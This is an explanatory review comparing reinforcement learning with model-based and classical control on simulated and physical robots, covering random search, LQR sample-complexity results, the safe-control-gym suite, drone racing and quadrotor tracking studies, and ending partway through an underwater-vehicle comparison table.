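RL's own test tasks had no known best answer. In 2018 researchers mostly compared methods on simulated bodies from a suite called OpenAI Gym, including the Half-Cheetah, a one-legged Hopper and a Humanoid, and nobody knew the highest score any policy could reach. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, wanted to find the simplest method that could solve these tasks. Their policy was a single matrix $\theta$ that multiplies the sensor readings, with no neural network. For each update, the program draws $N$ random directions $\delta_k$ and runs the robot twice for each, once with $\theta$ nudged along the direction and once with $\theta$ nudged the opposite way. It then changes the policy by

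$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[r(\theta+\nu\delta_k) - r(\theta-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k,$$

where $r$ is the total reward of a run, $\nu$ the size of the nudge and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The policy therefore drifts towards nudges that helped. The team added a few refinements, such as rescaling the sensor readings to comparable sizes and ignoring directions in which neither run did well.

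Random search matched or beat the published sample efficiency of deep RL (RL with neural networks) on most of the tasks. The Hopper reached its target score after about 2,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, and the four-legged Ant after about 21,000, compared with 73,500. But TRPO needed fewer episodes on a two-legged walker, and on the Half-Cheetah the algorithm SAC scored about 11,500 after ten million steps, more than twice random search's 5,024. The team measured computation only on the Humanoid, where random search took a median of 16 processor-hours, a fifteenth of the 240 that the fastest competing method needed. On smaller computers the saving was about twelvefold to sixteenfold.

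The comparison was not quite on equal terms. The rival scores came from other teams' papers, and Mania and colleagues changed the reward during training, though not in the final evaluation. The Humanoid earns 5 points for every time step in which it doesn't fall, so it can collect nearly 5,000 points in an episode by standing still. Random search kept finding policies that did this, so the team removed the bonus to get the robot moving. They also noticed that an earlier paper had counted the task as solved at 2,500 points, which the robot can reach without walking, and they set their own threshold at 6,000.

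Because the method needed little computation, the team could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a run) instead of the usual handful. About 70% of the runs produced a successful policy on each task except the two-legged walker, where only 20% did. Some of the slower Humanoid runs produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. With only three runs, a paper could easily have reported all successes or all failures.

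Mania and colleagues also objected to the way RL papers counted data. A typical paper reported the samples used in the final training run but not those used to choose the settings. With enough attempts, a researcher can find a step size that solves a simple problem in one step, but nobody would claim that the method needs only one sample. The team admitted that this practice had helped their own results, since each refinement they added and tuned made their method look more efficient. A sample budget that excludes tuning therefore understates how much data a method needs, probably most for methods with many settings. They recommended tuning on one set of problems and testing on another, and proposed LQR as a benchmark because researchers can generate endless new instances of it.

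### The gap on LQR

Recht ran such a comparison on a simple instance, in which a force must push an object to a target position. Nominal control estimated the matrices to three digits from one simulation of ten steps, and its controller was nearly optimal. Policy gradient, the model-free method behind PPO and TRPO, randomises its commands and shifts the policy towards those that turned out well. It needed thousands of times as many samples. But another model-free method, least-squares policy iteration, also did well with ten samples. It learns to predict future cost and chooses commands that keep it low.

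The ranking changed on a harder instance, an idealised data centre in which three heat sources warm each other and overheat unless a controller cools them. Least-squares policy iteration now did worse than random search, and all the model-free methods did far worse than nominal control. But nominal control often produced controllers that failed, because a small error in $A$ can make a heat source look as if it will cool by itself. The controller then does little to cool it, and its temperature keeps rising. Recht and his collaborators had developed a version that also estimates the model's error and designs the controller for the worst case within that error, and this version was much more reliable.

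Part of the explanation is that fitting a model uses more of the information in each observation. If the state has $n$ components, each step gives $n$ equations for fitting the model, one for each component of the next state, while a method that learns only to predict cost gets one. Tu and Recht (2019) formalized this intuition in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They proved that, for predicting the future cost of a given controller, fitting a model eventually beats a classic RL method, and that in one family of systems the advantage is a factor of $n$.

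They also compared how well nominal control and policy gradient find a good controller. For both, the excess cost over the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ runs, so a method with ten times the excess cost needs ten times as many runs to match the other. Policy gradient is noisy, and its performance depends heavily on the reference value that practitioners subtract from each run's cost to reduce the noise. The table gives the scaling for $n$ state variables, $d$ commands and runs of $T$ steps, with an example that ignores constant factors.

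| Method | Excess cost | Runs needed if $n=10$, $d=5$, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal control | at most about $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact effect of each command | at least about $nd^2/N$ | 5 |
| Policy gradient, exact future cost of each state as reference | at least about $Tn^2d/N$ | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, simple reference | at least about $T^2n^3d/N$ | 1,000,000 |

In this example, the model therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of between 5 and a million. The factor of 5 understates the model's advantage over policy gradient, because Tu and Recht assumed that policy gradient had the exact effect of each command. Calculating these effects requires the system's equations, so a real learner would have to estimate them from data.

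Tu and Recht's results hold in the limit of many runs. Their results for finding a controller cover only systems that are stable on their own, where control effort isn't penalized and the right command can cancel the predictable part of the next deviation. They chose these systems because policy gradient provably reaches the best controller on them, which it may not do elsewhere. Nominal control also starts with a large advantage because it correctly assumes that the system is linear.

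Fitting a model first doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed, even for linear systems. *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (2022) gives three numerical examples in which inferring a controller directly took fewer samples than learning even the smallest adequate model. The controllers only had to keep the system stable, which can take less information than minimising a cost function.

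For nonlinear robots, the benefit may depend on the test suite. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) examined MBPO, which learns a model of the simulated robot and uses it to generate extra training data for SAC. MBPO far outperformed plain SAC on OpenAI Gym with identical settings, but the paper's main concern was a gap between results on Gym and on another suite, DeepMind Control. The two suites use the same physics engine but differ in physical parameters, rewards and rules for ending an episode.

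### One test suite for both fields

LQR has no safety constraints, and its exact solution doesn't carry over to most robots. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) presented *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated tasks on which researchers from both fields could test their methods. The team included Brunke and Greeff, who had put the two fields' problems into a common form.

The suite keeps the interface of OpenAI Gym, through which a program sends a command and receives the next state and a reward. The team made three additions:

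- **Symbolic models.** At the start of each episode, the software supplies the equations of motion, the cost and the constraints as formulas. A control method can differentiate these formulas or plan with them, and an RL method can ignore them.
- **Constraints.** The user can set limits on the state, the command or both, and the software checks them at every step.
- **Disturbances.** The user can vary masses, lengths and starting positions, add noise or sudden jolts to commands and sensor readings, and apply outside forces such as wind.

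The original version has three machines: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. All three are unstable without control. The entire model of the simplest, the up-and-down drone, is $\ddot z = T/m - g$, where its upward acceleration $\ddot z$ is its thrust $T$ divided by its mass $m$, minus gravity $g$. The tasks are to hold a machine still or to make it follow a path. The team used the negative of the control engineer's quadratic cost as the RL reward, so both kinds of method could have the same objective.

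The methods came from both fields. LQR uses a linear approximation of each machine. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands, applies the first one, then plans again from the new state. GP-MPC adds a Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns the model's errors from data and estimates how uncertain its corrections are. PPO and SAC are model-free RL methods, and the team also included RL methods with added protection against constraint violations or disturbances.

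For the main comparison, GP-MPC started from a deliberately bad model, with parameters "overestimated by 150%", which taken literally means two and a half times the true values. Before GP-MPC had learned anything from data, its error was already as low as that of PPO and SAC after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It then reached its best performance with a tenth of the RL methods' data or less. All three ended up about equally accurate on the cart-pole. PPO could also match GP-MPC on the drone, but needed much more data.

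Yuan and colleagues described learning-based control as "orders of magnitude more data-efficient" than model-free RL, but attributed the difference largely to its prior model. Although that model's parameters were badly wrong, its equations still had the right form, which is probably why it helped so much. An engineer who misjudges the weight of the pole still knows which way it will fall when the cart moves. Recht had noted that MPC can correct many modelling errors because it replans after every step. LQR balanced the pole with the same wrong parameters and no learning.

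The experiment doesn't separate the value of the model from the value of the method that used it. PPO and SAC had no access to the wrong model, although they could have been trained in a simulator built from it before moving to the correct one. A cleaner comparison would use the same learner with and without prior knowledge. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) made a small comparison of this kind in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, training an RL program to swing up and balance a pole while the cart stayed within set limits. One version had a safety filter, which changed any command that would have taken the cart out of bounds, but only as much as necessary. This version kept the cart within the limits, and in this case the knowledge about safety built into the filter also reduced the training data needed to reach high scores.

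### Constraints, disturbances and tuning

Yuan and colleagues measured safety on the cart-pole as the fraction of time a controller violated its constraints. GP-MPC and a learned safety filter, both with the same bad model, reduced this fraction with far fewer training examples than PPO with a "safety layer", a network trained beforehand to correct unsafe commands. After training, all three did about equally well. Plain PPO also improved but didn't match GP-MPC or the learned filter.

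The team then gave the drone a path that went outside its permitted area. GP-MPC stayed within the limits and followed the path as closely as they allowed. PPO with the safety layer broke the constraints less than before but struggled to balance obeying them with following the path. The task is a useful test because it reveals which goal a controller prioritizes when it cannot meet both.

No method was best overall in the disturbance tests. When the team changed the length of the pole, LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than model-free RL, possibly because even an inexact model helps a controller handle similar machines. Training PPO on poles of varying length made it more robust. The model-based methods lost their advantage when the team added noise to the commands. GP-MPC may have done worse because the team had it issue commands less often to save computing time. An RL method trained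 against an adversary that disturbed its commands handled this noise well but was less robust to a changed pole.

All these comparisons depend on tuning. Yuan and colleagues said that quantitative comparisons require careful tuning and that finding the best settings was beyond the scope of their paper. They also found that PPO learned more steadily with larger batches of data, especially on the drone. The figure of 1,000 seconds therefore applies only to particular settings of PPO and SAC and leaves out the hidden attempts that Mania and colleagues wanted researchers to count.

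### No exchange rate

Even if the figure is right, a company deciding whether to build a model needs to know what 1,000 seconds of data would cost. If, hypothetically, test flights cost \$2 a second, including staff and repairs, the bad model is worth up to \$2,000, or 20 hours of work by an engineer at \$100 an hour. But safe-control-gym runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so a computer can generate the same data in under two minutes, which is too small a saving to justify 20 hours of work. This is possible only because somebody has already built a model for the simulator, as for any simulator.

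The hours are also hard to estimate. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* warns that identifying a real system can be slow and tedious and can require skilled staff. Measuring a drone's mass takes a minute, but modeling the airflow around its rotors might take months. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the prior knowledge each family of methods needs, but the entries have no common unit. Model-free RL needs a reward and defined states and actions, a Gaussian process needs assumptions about how smoothly the dynamics vary, and automatic tuning needs an existing controller. The authors still describe the model-free methods best suited to control as "extremely data hungry".

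An exact rate does exist in one special case. Schoellig and colleagues simulated a system that had to reach a goal on flat ground, where its motion is linear. Their controller planned directly from recorded data instead of equations. Theory says that it needs

$$N \ge (n_u+1)(L+T_{\mathrm{ini}}+n_x)-1$$

recorded steps, where $n_u$ is the number of commands, $L$ the number of steps it plans ahead, $T_{\mathrm{ini}}$ the number of recent steps it considers and $n_x$ the number of state variables. In this case the formula gives $2 \times (20+4+2) - 1 = 51$. With 51 steps of data, the controller behaved exactly like MPC with a perfect model, and further data brought no improvement. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and some error always remained. After suitable tuning, it approached the performance of MPC that used the flat-ground model, which was wrong.

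For more general problems, the theoretical saving in data depends on details the user may not know. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a learner that knows its model's rewards and transition probabilities are wrong by at most $\beta$. The best achievable total reward from any state and action then differs between the model and reality by at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. If an action looks worse in the model than the best one by more than about twice this amount, the learner can rule it out without trying it and needs data only on the remaining actions. The learner needs no data if this leaves one action in every state, but the model saves nothing if all the actions look equally good.

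Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, total rewards can reach 10 and the model's error is at most 1, so the learner can rule out any action that trails by more than about 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, total rewards can reach 100, but the error bound is also 100, so the learner cannot rule out any action. The same model may thus help with a short task but not with a long one. These are worst-case guarantees, and a model with mostly harmless errors would do better.

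### Plotting the trade-off without pricing it

A benchmark's designers could reply that they don't need to decide how much data a model is worth. They could plot performance against the amount of data for models of different quality, and let readers decide. If one method did better at every point, it would be the better choice however much data a reader thought a model was worth. If the curves crossed, readers could see which method did better with the quality of model and amount of data they had.

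There is some evidence that this works. *To Learn or Not to Learn* reports that a 2017 study by Koryakovskiy and colleagues found such a crossing for a pendulum on a cart. MPC did better when engineers could remove the model's errors by measuring the system's parameters. When they couldn't, RL did better once the errors passed a certain size. A 2021 study of adaptive cruise control by Lin and colleagues found that RL outperformed MPC when modelling errors were large and did about as well when they were small. An engineer who knows roughly how good the available model is can use such results without converting hours into seconds.

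Yuan and colleagues plotted only part of this picture, with learning curves that cover a wide range of data but only one quality of starting model. The software could produce the rest, since users can change masses and lengths. Model quality is harder to plot because it doesn't lie on a single scale. A model with double the correct mass and a model that omits the wind are wrong in different ways, and a controller may work well with one and fail with the other. The plot also wouldn't show how many hours it takes to turn a bad model into a good one. Benchmark designers could ask contributors to record their modelling and tuning time, so that readers could at least estimate the cost of that work.

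### Estimating the value of knowledge before training

*To Learn or Not to Learn*, from the Technical University of Munich, takes a different approach with its 2026 screening test, which needs no trained RL agent. The user supplies a model and some recorded data. The software first works out how large the disturbances must be for the model to account for every recorded run. It then simulates many runs with random disturbances of that size and compares two MPC controllers. The nominal controller assumes that there will be no disturbances, while an "oracle" knows every disturbance in advance. If their costs are $c_{\mathrm{nom}}$ and $c_*$, the knowledge advantage is

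$$\kappa = \text{average of } \left(1 - \frac{c_*}{c_{\mathrm{nom}}}\right).$$

A value of 0.04 means that perfect knowledge would cut the cost by 4% on average, so RL has little to gain. If $\kappa$ is large, the software checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a learner could discover. It measures how strongly the errors depend on the system's state and the command, then compares this with the dependence that appears by chance when errors from one recorded run are paired with states from another. The resulting learnability score, $\rho$, is 0 when the dependence is no stronger than chance and can rise to 1.

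The Munich team tried the test on five problems, then trained PPO and SAC on each to check its results. Each RL method had five training runs, and lower costs are better.

| Problem | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | MPC cost | Better RL method's mean cost | RL runs that beat MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, noise in velocity | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, noise in every state variable | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
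| Cart-pole, unmodelled friction and uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drone, unmodelled airflow near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

The test's verdict was right every time. The model of the reactor was wrong, but the reactor changes so slowly that MPC had time to correct its errors. On the cart-pole with noise in every state variable, knowing the noise in advance would have helped a lot, but the noise was random, so no learner could have predicted it. When the verdict was against RL, the test took between 3 and 9 minutes, while tuning and training an RL agent took 7 to 21 times as long. The RL times include the search for good settings, which was missing from the sample counts that Mania and colleagues criticised.

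The test is better at ruling RL out than at predicting how much RL will gain. On the uneven track $\kappa$ was 0.98, yet SAC's cost was only about 8% below that of MPC, and PPO failed to learn the task at all. This was also the only one of the five problems where the test favored trying RL, so there is little evidence about how often such a result is right. Estimating the disturbances becomes slow for larger systems, and took more than two hours for one with ten measured outputs. Because the user must supply a model, the test can't show whether building that model was worth the effort. For someone who already has a model, it gives the most that better knowledge could reduce the cost of the task, without converting hours into data.

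### Who uses the shared suite

The drone problem in that study came from safe-control-gym, so at least one recent team outside the original group has used the suite to compare RL with control. Other evidence of its use is thin. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls it the most suitable benchmark for the methods it covers, which need formulas for the dynamics to calculate whether a command is safe. *Soft MPCritic* (2026), a paper on combining RL with MPC, lists the suite in its references, but that doesn't show that anyone ran it. A University of Toronto thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, used it to test model-free RL on constraints, robustness and transfer, but the thesis was part of the work that produced the suite.

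Most of this interest comes from researchers who already work with models. The recent safe-RL studies by Li, Wagner, Tomilin and their colleagues used tasks derived from Safety Gym instead.

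## Two drone experiments that compared learned and classical controllers

Safe-control-gym gave methods from both fields the same goal, the quadratic cost that control engineers use. Researchers who later tested quadrotors (drones with four rotors) disagreed on whether a fair test needs a shared goal. In 2023 a team from the University of Zurich and Intel gave each method its own goal in a race, and RL won. In 2025 a team at the University of Pennsylvania gave RL and a classical controller the same goal and the same information, and found a much smaller performance gap than earlier papers had reported.

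### A race between three controllers

A racing drone must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as quickly as it can. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to control one. Trajectory tracking first spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, then uses MPC to hold the drone to the planned state at every instant. Contouring control needs only a path through the gates, with no timetable. It repeatedly plans a short stretch of flight that gets as far along the path as possible without straying from it.

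The RL policy had no plan to follow. It learned in a simulator through PPO, and its reward at step $k$ was

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - b\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position, $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation and $b$ a small constant, 0.01. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate, and the last discourages spinning. A crash cost 10 points and finishing earned 10.

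All three methods used the same nominal model, which treats the drone as a simple rigid body. The classical methods planned with it, and the RL policy trained on it. The team then tested each method on the nominal model, a more realistic simulation with detailed aerodynamics, and a physical drone. In simulation, they started each method from 50 random positions and delayed its commands by 40 milliseconds. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

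| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no laps, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | no laps, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the nominal simulation, the faster a method was, the less often it finished. Trajectory tracking had the best lap time because its plan uses all the motors' power, leaving none to correct errors. On the physical drone, it crashed immediately after launch.

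Trajectory tracking can fly the course, despite its 0% success rate in this comparison. An earlier team completed every flight on the same track, averaging 6.12 seconds a lap, by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. Another team used contouring control at 5.8 seconds, after an expert gave up some speed for reliability. Song and colleagues mention both results but leave them out of their table, which compares the methods near the limit of speed. Someone who can't risk losing a drone might reasonably prefer the method that finished every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap to one with an 85% chance of finishing at 5.35.

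The RL policy did even better on a more powerful drone, completing all 15 laps. After ten minutes of training, it beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion, on a second track. However, it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system and a shorter reaction time than the pilots.

### A better optimiser or a better objective

Song and colleagues considered whether RL won because it is better at optimising any given objective or because it had a better objective.

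To test the first, they trained an RL policy on the objective that MPC uses for trajectory tracking,

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \lVert x_k - x_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_Q + \lVert u_k - u_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_R,$$

which penalises any difference between the drone's state $x_k$ and command $u_k$ and the planned ones. As in LQR, $Q$ and $R$ set the prices. MPC followed the plan more closely than RL in both simulations. The RL policy still passed every gate in the nominal simulation and matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds, but both controllers failed in the realistic one.

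To test the second explanation, they trained policies with the same RL algorithm on two objectives, tracking the plan and making progress towards the gates. Both policies did well in the nominal simulation. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate. Together, the two tests cover three combinations of control method and objective.

| | Objective: follow the plan | Objective: progress towards gates |
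|---|---|---|
| MPC | Smaller tracking error; failed in the realistic simulation | Not tested |
| RL | Larger tracking error; failed in the realistic simulation | Passed every gate in both simulations |

They concluded that RL's advantage came from a better objective rather than better optimisation. They argued that a timed plan keeps advancing when the drone falls behind, so the controller tries to reach a state that may no longer be achievable and can cut a corner or hit a gate on the way. A policy rewarded for progress has no schedule to catch up with, and it learns to keep away from the edges of gates because crashes are heavily penalised.

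The gate-progress reward was the better objective, but it is still a hand-designed proxy for lap time. Over one leg of the course, the progress terms add up to the distance between the starting point and the gate, however long the drone takes. Flying faster helps only because RL discounts later rewards and because a fast drone starts collecting progress towards the next gate sooner. Song and colleagues describe all three objectives as proxies for minimum time, which is too infrequent a signal to learn from easily.

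In the main race, RL also had the advantage of being trained with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated drone's physical properties so that the policy learns to cope with a range of machines. The team varied the drone's drag and its response to thrust commands, the same two properties as in the nominal test. The classical controllers planned with one fixed model. However, randomisation can't be the whole explanation, because the team switched it off for the test of the two objectives and the gate-progress policy still succeeded.

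The empty cell, classical control with the gate-progress objective, matters more. Standard MPC solvers need an objective that changes smoothly, but gate progress jumps whenever the target switches to the next gate. Song and colleagues therefore treated it as an objective that classical optimal control could not use. If no model-based method could use it, the better objective would be an advantage of RL itself, and separating the effect of the objective from the effect of the method would make little practical difference.

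### Replies from model-based control

This was not true of every method. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, gave the gate-progress objective to MPPI, a controller that uses a model of the drone but doesn't need a smooth objective. At each step, MPPI simulates thousands of random variations of its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. The team added a penalty to keep the drone near the centre of each gate as it passes through. They also used MPPI for the two older objectives and compared it with a conventional solver. Their simulated flights lasted three laps.

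| Track | Planned optimum | Contouring, conventional solver | Contouring, MPPI | Gate progress, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simulated | 7.29 s | 7.65 s | 7.14 s | 7.47 s |
| Figure-8, simulated | 10.72 s | 12.03 s | 10.26 s | 11.16 s |
| Split-S, simulated | 16.52 s | 17.10 s | 17.43 s | 17.16 s |
| Small circle, physical drone | 6.33 s | 5.84 s | 7.13 s | 6.56 s |

Some flights beat the planned optimum, presumably because the controllers passed farther from the gate centres than planned. When MPPI optimised both objectives, flights with the gate-progress objective were slower than those with the contouring objective on two of the three simulated tracks. They were faster on the physical drone, but the conventional solver with the contouring objective was faster still. Zhao and colleagues attribute MPPI's weaker performance on the physical drone to the onboard computer, which could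 handle only a quarter as many random plans.

These results show that a model-based controller can use RL's objective, but not that the objective makes a drone faster. They also don't settle the claim about robustness. Gate progress stood out in Zurich because it still worked when the model of the drone changed, but Zhao and colleagues used one model in all their simulations and reported no success rates.

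Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) kept the contouring objective but made three changes to the controller in *MPCC++*. They replaced the reward for staying near the path at each gate with a hard constraint, a virtual tunnel that narrows at the gates. They corrected the model with data from real flights. They also used an automatic search to choose the controller's settings based on lap time, instead of having an expert tune them by hand. The new version completed every flight, in simulation and on a physical drone, with lap times similar to those of the best RL policy. Because *MPCC++* combined all three changes, the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used real flight data, unlike Song's RL policy, which was trained purely in simulation.

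Two members of the Zurich team, Angel Romero and Davide Scaramuzza, worked on both papers. Within about a year of the race, they had helped bring a losing method level with the winner, which is evidence against the idea that comparisons on unequal terms hold a field back. But they worked in one laboratory, so they didn't have to work across separate research communities.

Later authors disagree about what the race established. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring controllers as more consistent than RL over repeated real flights, at comparable lap times. The 50% and 85% in Song's table show the opposite order for consistency. *Agile Robotics* (2024), a summary of the Zurich research, repeats the original conclusion unchanged. In *Race to Recovery* (2026), Ilie, Cabral and Givigi present the better objective as the established reason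 for RL's lead. They chose RL for a system that regains control of skidding cars, partly because of that evidence.

### Three kinds of unequal access

The Pennsylvania team studied a different task, in which the drone must follow a moving target along a given curve. The usual classical method is geometric control. It works out the acceleration that would bring the drone back to the target, tilts the drone to produce that acceleration, and uses a second loop to hold the tilt. Apart from a correction for gravity, the desired acceleration is

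$$a = -K_p\,(p - p_d) - K_v\,(v - v_d) + \ddot p_d,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, $p_d$ and $v_d$ are the target's, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ are gains that set how strongly the drone reacts. The last term, $\ddot p_d$, is the target's own acceleration. Engineers call it feedforward, because it lets the drone act on where the path is going before an error appears.

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argued that papers comparing this method with RL had given RL better access to three things:

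- **The objective.** RL trains on a precise reward, while engineers usually tune a geometric controller by hand until it seems good enough.
- **Task data.** RL often practises the task on which it will be tested. Engineers tend to set the gains while the drone hovers, partly to avoid crashes, and then keep them for everything else.
- **The future path.** RL policies often see the next few points on the curve, while many versions of the geometric controller leave out some or all of the feedforward terms.

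In a fair comparison, the future path counts as prior knowledge and the task data counts toward the sample budget. The objective is partly a success criterion, but only if the method can use it before the test and is also judged by it afterwards.

The team surveyed twelve earlier papers, of which only four compared RL with a geometric controller. Five of the others were about classical control and included no RL, and three were about RL but included no geometric controller. In all four comparisons, the researchers had optimised RL for an objective but had not done the same for the geometric controller. The other two inequalities were much rarer. According to the survey table, three of the four papers gave neither method practice on moving targets or a view of the future path. The fourth, which introduced a learned controller called DATT in 2023, gave RL more of both.

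Kunapuli and colleagues then measured how much each inequality affected the results. They first gave both methods the same reward, the same practice curves and the next ten points of the path. They trained the RL policy with PPO for 200 million simulated steps and used an automatic search to choose the geometric controller's eight gains based on the same reward. They then removed these advantages one at a time and ran each version 1,000 times. The table shows results for a quadrotor that had to keep the tip of its rigid arm on the target. The maximum reward is 15.

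| Version | Reward | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| RL, full access | 13.62 | 0.12 m |
| Geometric, full access | 13.79 | 0.14 m |
| Geometric, gains set by hand | 13.49 | 0.17 m |
| Geometric, gains tuned for hovering | 13.70 | 0.15 m |
| Geometric, no future path | 11.94 | 0.32 m |
| RL, trained for hovering | 13.49 | 0.17 m |
| RL, no future path | 11.56 | 0.41 m |

With full access, the geometric controller earned slightly more reward than RL. Setting its gains by hand put RL ahead, so an unequal objective alone can reverse a ranking. Tuning the gains for hovering reduced its reward very little. Removing access to the future path reduced the geometric controller's reward about six times as much as hand-tuning did, and reduced RL's reward by at least as much.

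These figures support a more specific criticism of earlier papers than Kunapuli and colleagues suggest. The most damaging inequality, in access to the future path, appeared in only one of the four comparisons. The inequality that appeared in all four made a difference of about 0.3 points out of 15. Kunapuli and colleagues didn't repeat any of the earlier experiments, so their results show that such inequalities can mislead, but not that any particular published ranking was wrong.

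Equal tuning can also change the ranking of classical methods. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) compared four classical quadrotor controllers, first with fixed settings and then with the best of twelve candidate settings for each. Sliding-mode control went from last place to first. It stayed first with 48 candidates, but its lead depended on a wider search range for one of its gains. Giving every method the same number of tuning attempts therefore doesn't quite make a comparison fair, because someone who knows where to search still has an advantage.

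MPC also has to finish its calculations before the next command is due, a requirement that a simulation can hide. In the same study, Dao and colleagues replayed the delays they had measured on a desktop computer, and three of four MPC versions failed in flight. With the delays from a small Raspberry Pi computer, all four failed. Limiting the number of calculation steps prevented the missed deadlines.

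### Close results and a broad claim

Kunapuli and colleagues compared the best version of each controller on the plain quadrotor as well as the one with the arm.

| Machine | Controller | Reward | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | RL | 14.20 | 0.119 m | 0.274 rad |
| Plain quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 m | 0.483 rad |
| Quadrotor with arm | RL | 13.62 | 0.118 m | 0.487 rad |
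| Quadrotor with arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 m | 0.405 rad |

They concluded that geometric control outperforms RL on the reward, "reversing claims of prior literature". The table supports this only for the drone with an arm. On the plain quadrotor, RL was ahead on all three measures, and its lead in reward was more than four times the geometric controller's lead on the drone with an arm. The abstract makes a more careful claim, that the gaps are much smaller than earlier papers reported.

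The lead on the drone with an arm is also narrow. At about three standard errors over 1,000 trials, it probably isn't due to luck in the trials, but another training run could produce a somewhat better or worse policy. The lead is still surprising, because the team had expected the arm to handicap a method designed to control the drone's centre of mass.

RL gets close to the target faster but keeps a small offset, while the geometric controller takes longer but reaches the target almost exactly. Their ranking by average error can therefore depend on how long a trial lasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both drones start 0.5 m from the target. The RL drone stays there for 0.3 seconds and then remains 0.05 m off, while the geometric controller's drone stays there for 0.5 seconds and then has no error. Over 5 seconds, the root-mean-square error is 0.13 m for RL and 0.16 m for the geometric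 controller. Over 60 seconds, the ranking reverses, with 0.06 m for RL and 0.05 m for the geometric controller.

A ball-catching test showed when speed matters most by varying how long the drone with an arm had to reach the point where a thrown ball would come down. The team used controllers optimised for hovering, because the task is to reach a fixed point from some distance away. One RL policy observed the tip of the arm, and a second observed only the centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

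| Time to catch | RL, observing the arm tip | RL, observing the centre of mass | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The two controllers performed almost equally well with two seconds available, but RL was far better with less time, even when it had the same observations as the geometric controller. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the geometric controller's two-stage structure limits it in very fast manoeuvres, because it must tilt the drone before it can accelerate sideways.

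They ran all these tests in simulation, and two further tests give mixed evidence about how the controllers would perform on real machines. When they varied the mass, inertia and thrust of the plain quadrotor, a kind of variation RL could practise on, RL's lead in reward almost doubled. But when they added realistic motor delays and limits, the reward of an RL policy trained without them fell to 2.9, while a geometric controller tuned without them still earned 12.7. An RL policy trained with the delays earned 13.1.

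That seems at odds with the race, where a policy trained on a simple model transferred easily to a physical drone. The difference may be partly due to what each policy controlled. Song's policy output a target thrust and rotation rate, which a faster conventional controller then tracked. The Pennsylvania policy commanded the turning forces directly, without a lower-level controller to compensate for the motors' delay. If so, the most successful RL system in these experiments owed some of its robustness to classical control.

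### A shared vehicle under water

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, October 2026) extended the comparison to more methods. It compared four RL policies with six classical controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to follow an L-shaped pipeline about 10 metres long at a distance of 1.2 metres. All ten were tested with the same equations of motion, measurements of error along the route and scoring program. Each attempted 30 episodes with rocks in different places. The table shows eight of the ten.

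| Controller | Type | Episodes completed | Error in distance from pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | RL | 0% | 0.055 m |
| TRPO | RL | 100% | 0.142 m |
| PPO | RL | 100% | 0.146 m |
| MPC | Classical | 80% | 0.177 m |
| PID | Classical | 100% | 0.215 m |
| Feedback linearisation | Classical | 100% | 0.231 m |
| Sliding-mode control | Classical | 100% | 0.293 m |
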